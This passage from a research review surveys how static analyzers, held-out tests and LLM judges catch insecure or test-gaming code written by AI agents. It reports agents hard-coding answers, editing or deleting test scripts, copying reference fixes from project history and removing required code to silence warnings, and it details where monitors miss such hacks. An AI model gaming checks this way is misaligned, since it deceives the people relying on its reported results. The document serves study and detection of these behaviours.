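### Matching totals and overlapping warnings

Two checks can also agree on how many programs are unsafe while disagreeing about which ones. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two static security tools with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Each task targeted one known type of weakness, and the reviewers looked only for that type. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, and the figure for Semgrep, one of the tools, was 60%. But Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and only 52%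 of its warnings were correct. The totals were close because it wrongly flagged about as many secure programs as it missed vulnerable ones.

The other tool, CodeQL, found 34% of the vulnerable programs, compared with Semgrep's 54%. Both tools found 30%, so together they found 58% (34 + 54 − 30), only 4 percentage points more than Semgrep alone. CodeQL was more useful for confirming warnings, because 76% were correct when both tools agreed. ESBMC and the sanitizers overlapped far less, but nobody knows how many of ESBMC's extra warnings were real, so the lower overlap doesn't show that they are a better pair.

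Code can be open to attack even when two static tools flag nothing in it. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Semgrep and the Python security tool Bandit on 1,355 programs from three security datasets. Neither tool flagged anything in 654 of them. An AI agent then read those 654 programs and flagged 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of them, and a second agent tried to exploit each weakness in an isolated environment. It succeeded in 83 programs, or 12.7% of the 654. Counting partial successes raises this to 14.5%.

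These percentages would be a poor estimate for ordinary code, because 88% of the confirmed weaknesses came from a dataset of deliberately risky programs. In a dataset of more typical programming tasks, the second agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspicions. However, it never tested the 419 files in which the first agent had suspected nothing, so it may have missed some weaknesses.

Both agents also used the same model, GPT-5.4 nano, and could share its mistakes. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that the second agent confirmed every suspected case of a weak random-number generator. Often it only had to show that the generator wasn't suitable for cryptography, which the first agent could already see in the code. Whether that is a fault depends on what the program is for, since a predictable generator is dangerous for creating passwords but harmless for shuffling a playlist.

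### When a model tries to satisfy the warnings

A model may act on a warning that doesn't fit the task, where a developer could ignore it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tested passing warnings to a model while it is still writing. In a method called Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it gives a warning, the system deletes everything from the flagged line onward, adds the warning and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt tells the model to follow the advice only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

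The researchers tried this with three models on three sets of Python tasks. They measured security with security tests, real attacks or an LLM judge, depending on the set, to avoid judging the programs by the same warnings that had guided them.

Steering a model with analyzer warnings can fix only the weaknesses that the analyzer flags. On SecEvalPlus, analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so a model that fixed every flagged weakness would still have left more than 94% of those programs insecure. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no recognizable pattern in the code.

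On BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks, the most frequent warning contradicted the request. The server had to accept connections from outside its container, which meant listening on `0.0.0.0`. Semgrep warns against this because it can expose a server to people who shouldn't reach it. In 83 cases, this warning appeared on a task that the same model had completed successfully without guidance. The models removed the required address in 79 of those cases, despite the instruction to put the task first.

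A server that accepts connections only from its own machine is useless to outside users but hard to attack. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering reduced the share of servers that the attacks broke into from 32.1% to 22.2%, but it also reduced the share that worked from 65.9% to 48.0% and the share that was both working and secure from 38.9% to 28.6%.

The results were better on RiskyPy, a benchmark of tasks chosen because analyzers flagged typical solutions. Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The analyzer's warnings may explain little of that gain, because asking the model to criticize and revise its own code without them gave 63.5%. But Steering needed far less output, 1.7 times the usual amount compared with 18.3 times for self-criticism. Two older Qwen2.5 models didn't benefit from Steering. They often removed the flagged code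 and then failed to write a working replacement.

Counting warnings would have exaggerated DeepSeek's improvement on RiskyPy. The share of its programs that worked and had no warnings rose by 47 percentage points, from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the gain was only 12 points when the LLM judge assessed security. Many of the original programs had warnings but were already secure, so removing the warnings did not make them more secure. A rewrite can also hide a weakness from the analyzer without fixing it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a risk of using static verdicts as a reward.

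Giving the model test results as well as warnings could help prevent such damage. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, built a framework that does this for C. They adapted 100 basic Python problems and gave them to four open-weight models that are now old. All four models produced code that compiled for 89 of the problems, which left 356 programs to check.

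Of the 356 programs, 201 passed their tests, with success rates between 46% and 65% depending on the model. Infer, a static analyzer from Meta, checked mainly for memory errors and flagged 28 programs. Its warnings were fairly reliable, since a manual check found that only 5 of 44 were false. But Infer gave no warning for at least 127 of the 155 programs that failed their tests.

The models were poor at judging the code themselves. Gemma 7B labeled almost every program correct, while Llama 3 8B labeled almost all of them wrong. They did better at repairs when they received a specific failed test or warning and had up to six attempts. The best model, Llama 3 70B, repaired 59% of the programs that had failed their tests and removed 89% of Infer's warnings. Across all four models, 39 warnings remained after the repairs, but Dolcetti and colleagues found that only one was real.

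However, they judged the safety repairs by running Infer again, so a repair that removed a warning but changed the function's result would still have counted as a success. The framework already has tests for every problem, and running them after each safety repair would catch some of these errors. Running tests would have caught the unreachable servers on BaxBench, where the tests had to connect from outside the container.

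## Can combined checks catch code written to satisfy the tests instead of the task?

A model can satisfy a checker by removing a warning without fixing the weakness. Similarly, it can pass tests through reward hacking, which means getting a passing result without solving the task, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files.

An honest misreading of the task can produce the same test results as code written only to satisfy the tests. The original customer function attempts the task but gets a rule wrong, while the one-line version, `return ["Ana"]`, doesn't attempt it. Both pass the original test, and both fail if Bo has two orders of 60 and Ana has none. Telling them apart requires inspecting the code, which shows that the one-line version ignores its input.

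In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass a hack only if there is evidence that the agent had a specific way around the task, deliberately chose to use it, and thereby affected the grade or intended to. In one of their cases, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading rules required an existing one. The benchmark still accepted the work. They classed this as an unearned pass but not a hack, because nothing showed that the agent was exploiting the grader.

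### Held-out tests, file checks and a judge

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, a solution file, the tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The study held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The main comparison used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

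Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. Each agent hard-coded answers to two to four of these. On the other 145 problems, Claude wrote three hacks, and Codex and Gemini wrote one each. Claude also wrote "heuristic" solutions to about a fifth of those 145. One searched exhaustively for small inputs and always returned 0 for large ones. The researchers counted these solutions separately from hacks because they might be a best effort at a problem the model couldn't solve.

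The dynamic signal was passing the visible tests but failing a held-out one. The static signal was any change to the test files. The third signal came from an LLM judge that read the problem and the final solution. The researchers reviewed the 27 flagged cases by hand and spot-checked the rest.

The held-out tests flagged 14 solutions. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The study's tables list 14 hacks in total, so the held-out tests found half of them. Of the other seven hacks, three had failed the visible tests and four passed all the tests.

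Held-out tests can miss a program that mixes a general algorithm with a shortcut, because it may be right on most inputs. If it is right on 95% of inputs like those in the tests, it has about a 60% chance of passing ten independent held-out tests. The held-out tests also came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. Three of Claude's heuristics passed every test because a problem's tests were poorly distributed, and more tests of the same kind might not have exposed them.

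The file check reliably detected whether a file had changed, but a change was little indication of whether the solution was sound. Only Gemini triggered the check. It deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both numbers), each time after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up. It also edited the script once. The researchers classed that edit as a hack, but the solution also passed the original script. The check can't detect hard-coded answers because they leave the test files unchanged.

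The judge did better than either. The table shows the errors of five of the seven models that the researchers tried as judges. Each model judged 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which the researchers counted as hacks. The first number in each cell is how many submissions the judge wrongly flagged, and the second is how many hacks it missed.

| Judge | Unambiguous problems | Ambiguous problems |
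|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

A judge can recognize a list of stored answers whether or not the program passes its tests. But GPT-5's two misses were both on a problem with an incorrect test. The submitted code included special logic to satisfy that test, which the judge could easily mistake for an ordinary bug because it had not seen the tests. Showing it the tests might have helped.

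The results probably make the judges look somewhat better than they are. Judges helped select the cases for human review, so a hack that no signal flagged would normally count as honest code. The comparison also includes hacks that failed the visible tests, and a developer would have rejected those anyway. On the unambiguous problems, only two hacks produced wrong programs that passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests caught both.

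False alarms also matter more when hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs. The monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of hack-free runs. At those rates, a monitor would flag about 15 of the 18 hacks and about 35 hack-free runs.

A failed held-out test doesn't reveal why the program failed. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, nevertheless use such failures to measure reward hacking. Agents build 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers, with visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests then combine the features, and the measure is

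Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which is plainly a hack. But an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together also has a positive Δ. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if many failures came from lack of skill.

### Tasks that a correct program can't pass

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the tests contradict the request. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to alter tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, either by changing one expected result to a wrong value or by adding a test that required a different result for the same input. They told the agents to put the request first, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For the customer function, the altered test might require `["Bo"]`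 when Ana has spent 150 and Bo 40. A correct function would fail this test, so passing it is evidence that the code doesn't match the request.

An altered test is useful only if it is impossible to pass honestly. The researchers ran each altered SWE-bench test on the developers' fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded it if either passed, which left 349 tasks. They couldn't do the same for the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which had no reference solutions.

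GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, it passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest. These rates therefore describe GPT-5's behavior under particular instructions rather than a fixed tendency.

A pass proves that the code conflicts with the request, but the motive can still be unclear. Gabor and colleagues note that correcting a wrong test, which counts as cheating here, is arguably what a developer would want. A programmer who saw a test that expected `["Bo"]` might also suspect that the request was wrong, since developers express their intent in tests too. Contradictory tests make the motive clearer, because a program can pass them unedited only by doing something artificial, such as counting its own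 calls and changing its answer.

Visible tests can also influence a model when they agree with the request. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five small models 148 hard Python tasks. Without tests, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. With all the tests in the prompt, they solved 37.2% to 54.7%. Adding an instruction not to use the tests did not lower that range (37.8% to 56.8%), so the models clearly used them anyway.

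The models' programs were not necessarily hacks. When the models saw only about half the tests, they solved 29.1% to 42.6% of the tasks. A solution had to pass the hidden half too, so memorizing the visible answers would not normally have been enough. One task asked for a program that read "a given URL or local file", and the tests showed that local files would be given as addresses beginning with `file://`. Using a test to find out how local files would be specified would be good practice if the prompt allowed it.

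Sometimes copying from the tests made the code worse. In one task, a program was supposed to raise an error if data was missing. When OpenCoder could see all the tests, it set the default value to an empty dictionary like one in the tests, so the error never occurred. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found such cases by inspecting just over 30 tasks with large differences between conditions, so they can't estimate how common these cases are. Their experiment shows that tests influenced the models overall, but it doesn't show which individual programs were hacks.

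*ImpossibleBench* can also measure how well judges work, because every passing program violates the request. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the request was to stop relying on outdated option names in the web framework Django, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The agent gave the old name priority and cited backward compatibility, and the judge accepted that explanation. A test written from the request would have failed the code regardless of the explanation.

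### Showing a judge several sessions together

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests whether judges detect reward hacks better when they can compare coding sessions. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains records of 517 sessions, 249 of them without a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated these synthetic sessions on request, and three software engineers checked them and accepted about 81%. Judges saw either one session at a time or groups of five or ten that mixed hacks with honest work.

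GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. These figures aren't the share of hacks it caught. They are macro F1 scores, which average the results for hacked and honest sessions. For each category,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the judge's labels for that category that were right, and *R* is the share of the category's sessions it found. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was right every time it flagged a single session but missed so many hacks that its score was low. In groups of ten, its score rose by 34 percentage points.

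When judges had to name the type of hack, most of the improvement came with groups of five sessions, and larger groups added little. Judges also did better when more of the sessions in a group were honest, perhaps because this gave them a clearer idea of normal work. Successful judgments often cited specific code and compared it with a legitimate alternative. But TRACE's sessions come from many scenarios, so the experiment doesn't directly show how much a judge would gain from seeing several attempts at the same request.

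Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 sessions for each judge to learn why it missed hacks. Judges often dismissed inadequate solutions as poor engineering rather than hacks, even with a clearer prompt. They also excused hacks that the user had accepted or the agent had openly described. A user's acceptance is weak evidence that the code does the task, because a user relying on the tests would also accept code that only satisfies them.

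Calling a hack poor engineering is not always an obvious mistake, because TRACE's categories include tangled code and excessive comments, which an honest but careless programmer might also produce. The model that writes an invented session is told which hack to include, but a judge of real code has no such instructions to consult. The judges were much better at identifying the type of hack when it involved visible manipulation, such as altered tests, than when it depended on the code's purpose.

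### Audits of current models

Staged examples are useful for comparing detectors, but the results may not carry over to ordinary work. TRACE's hacks are fictional. *EvilGenie* and *ImpossibleBench* record what real agents did, but in settings that made hacking easy or made it impossible to pass the tests honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reports average hacking rates of 21% to 76% across agents, though these rates also depend on which shortcuts the researchers planted.

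Luo and colleagues at Scale AI instead examined 3,810 passing runs on five existing benchmarks. A program first searches each run's record for warning signs, such as access to project history, outside websites or grading files. If the agent looked at the history, the program also compares what the agent saw with what it submitted. An LLM judge then classifies the run and a second judge challenges the verdict. If the two disagree, another model decides. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which a single judge uses evidence from text searches for copied or downloaded source code.

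The table gives results for SWE-Bench Pro tasks that models from the same company had passed, although the newest model in each group passed fewer of them.

| Model | Tasks with a confirmed hack |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) |

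The recent drop doesn't necessarily mean the models became more honest. They did not all have the same access to project history and the internet, and most of the drop was in hacks that used the history. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts per task, while the others had one. A model that stops hacking may fail a task and disappear from the count, but this explains little of the change for Fable, because Fable 5 had hacked 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

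In many of these hacks, the agent found the developers' fix in the project's history and copied it. The copied code may do exactly what the user wanted, so it can be a hack without being a false pass. It would pass held-out tests, match the reference in differential testing, and look like a good solution to a judge who read only the final code. The evidence of copying is in the record of the agent's commands, which analysis of the finished program doesn't include.

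To check their method, two of the researchers classified 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched theirs on all of them. Those were probably the clearer cases, so the method's accuracy on runs where the researchers disagreed is unknown.

*TestJack* focuses on what the submitted code does. An AI agent searches each passing patch for hard-coded answers, special handling of tested inputs and branches that no test runs. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the patch must fail and the reference solution must pass. A second agent then checks whether the request itself requires the tested behavior, without using the reference, to avoid penalizing a patch merely for differing from it.

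The method rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, the Datacurve benchmark that had done well in Datacurve's own audit. These rates cover all faulty code, not just code written to satisfy the tests. One rejected patch cut off part of a compressed file to make it small enough to pass, which left the file unreadable. Another did not handle the case where a program assigns a list to a reversed copy of itself. A new test could expose either fault, but only the first patch's code suggested an attempt to satisfy the existing test.

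The number of rejections also depends on how the researchers apply the new tests. In a partial audit, they audited a few patches per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, this rejected 1,863 patches, while the full audit rejected 1,265. The full audit rejected only 49% of the patches that the partial audit rejected, which the researchers attribute mainly to requests that didn't clearly state what the code should do.
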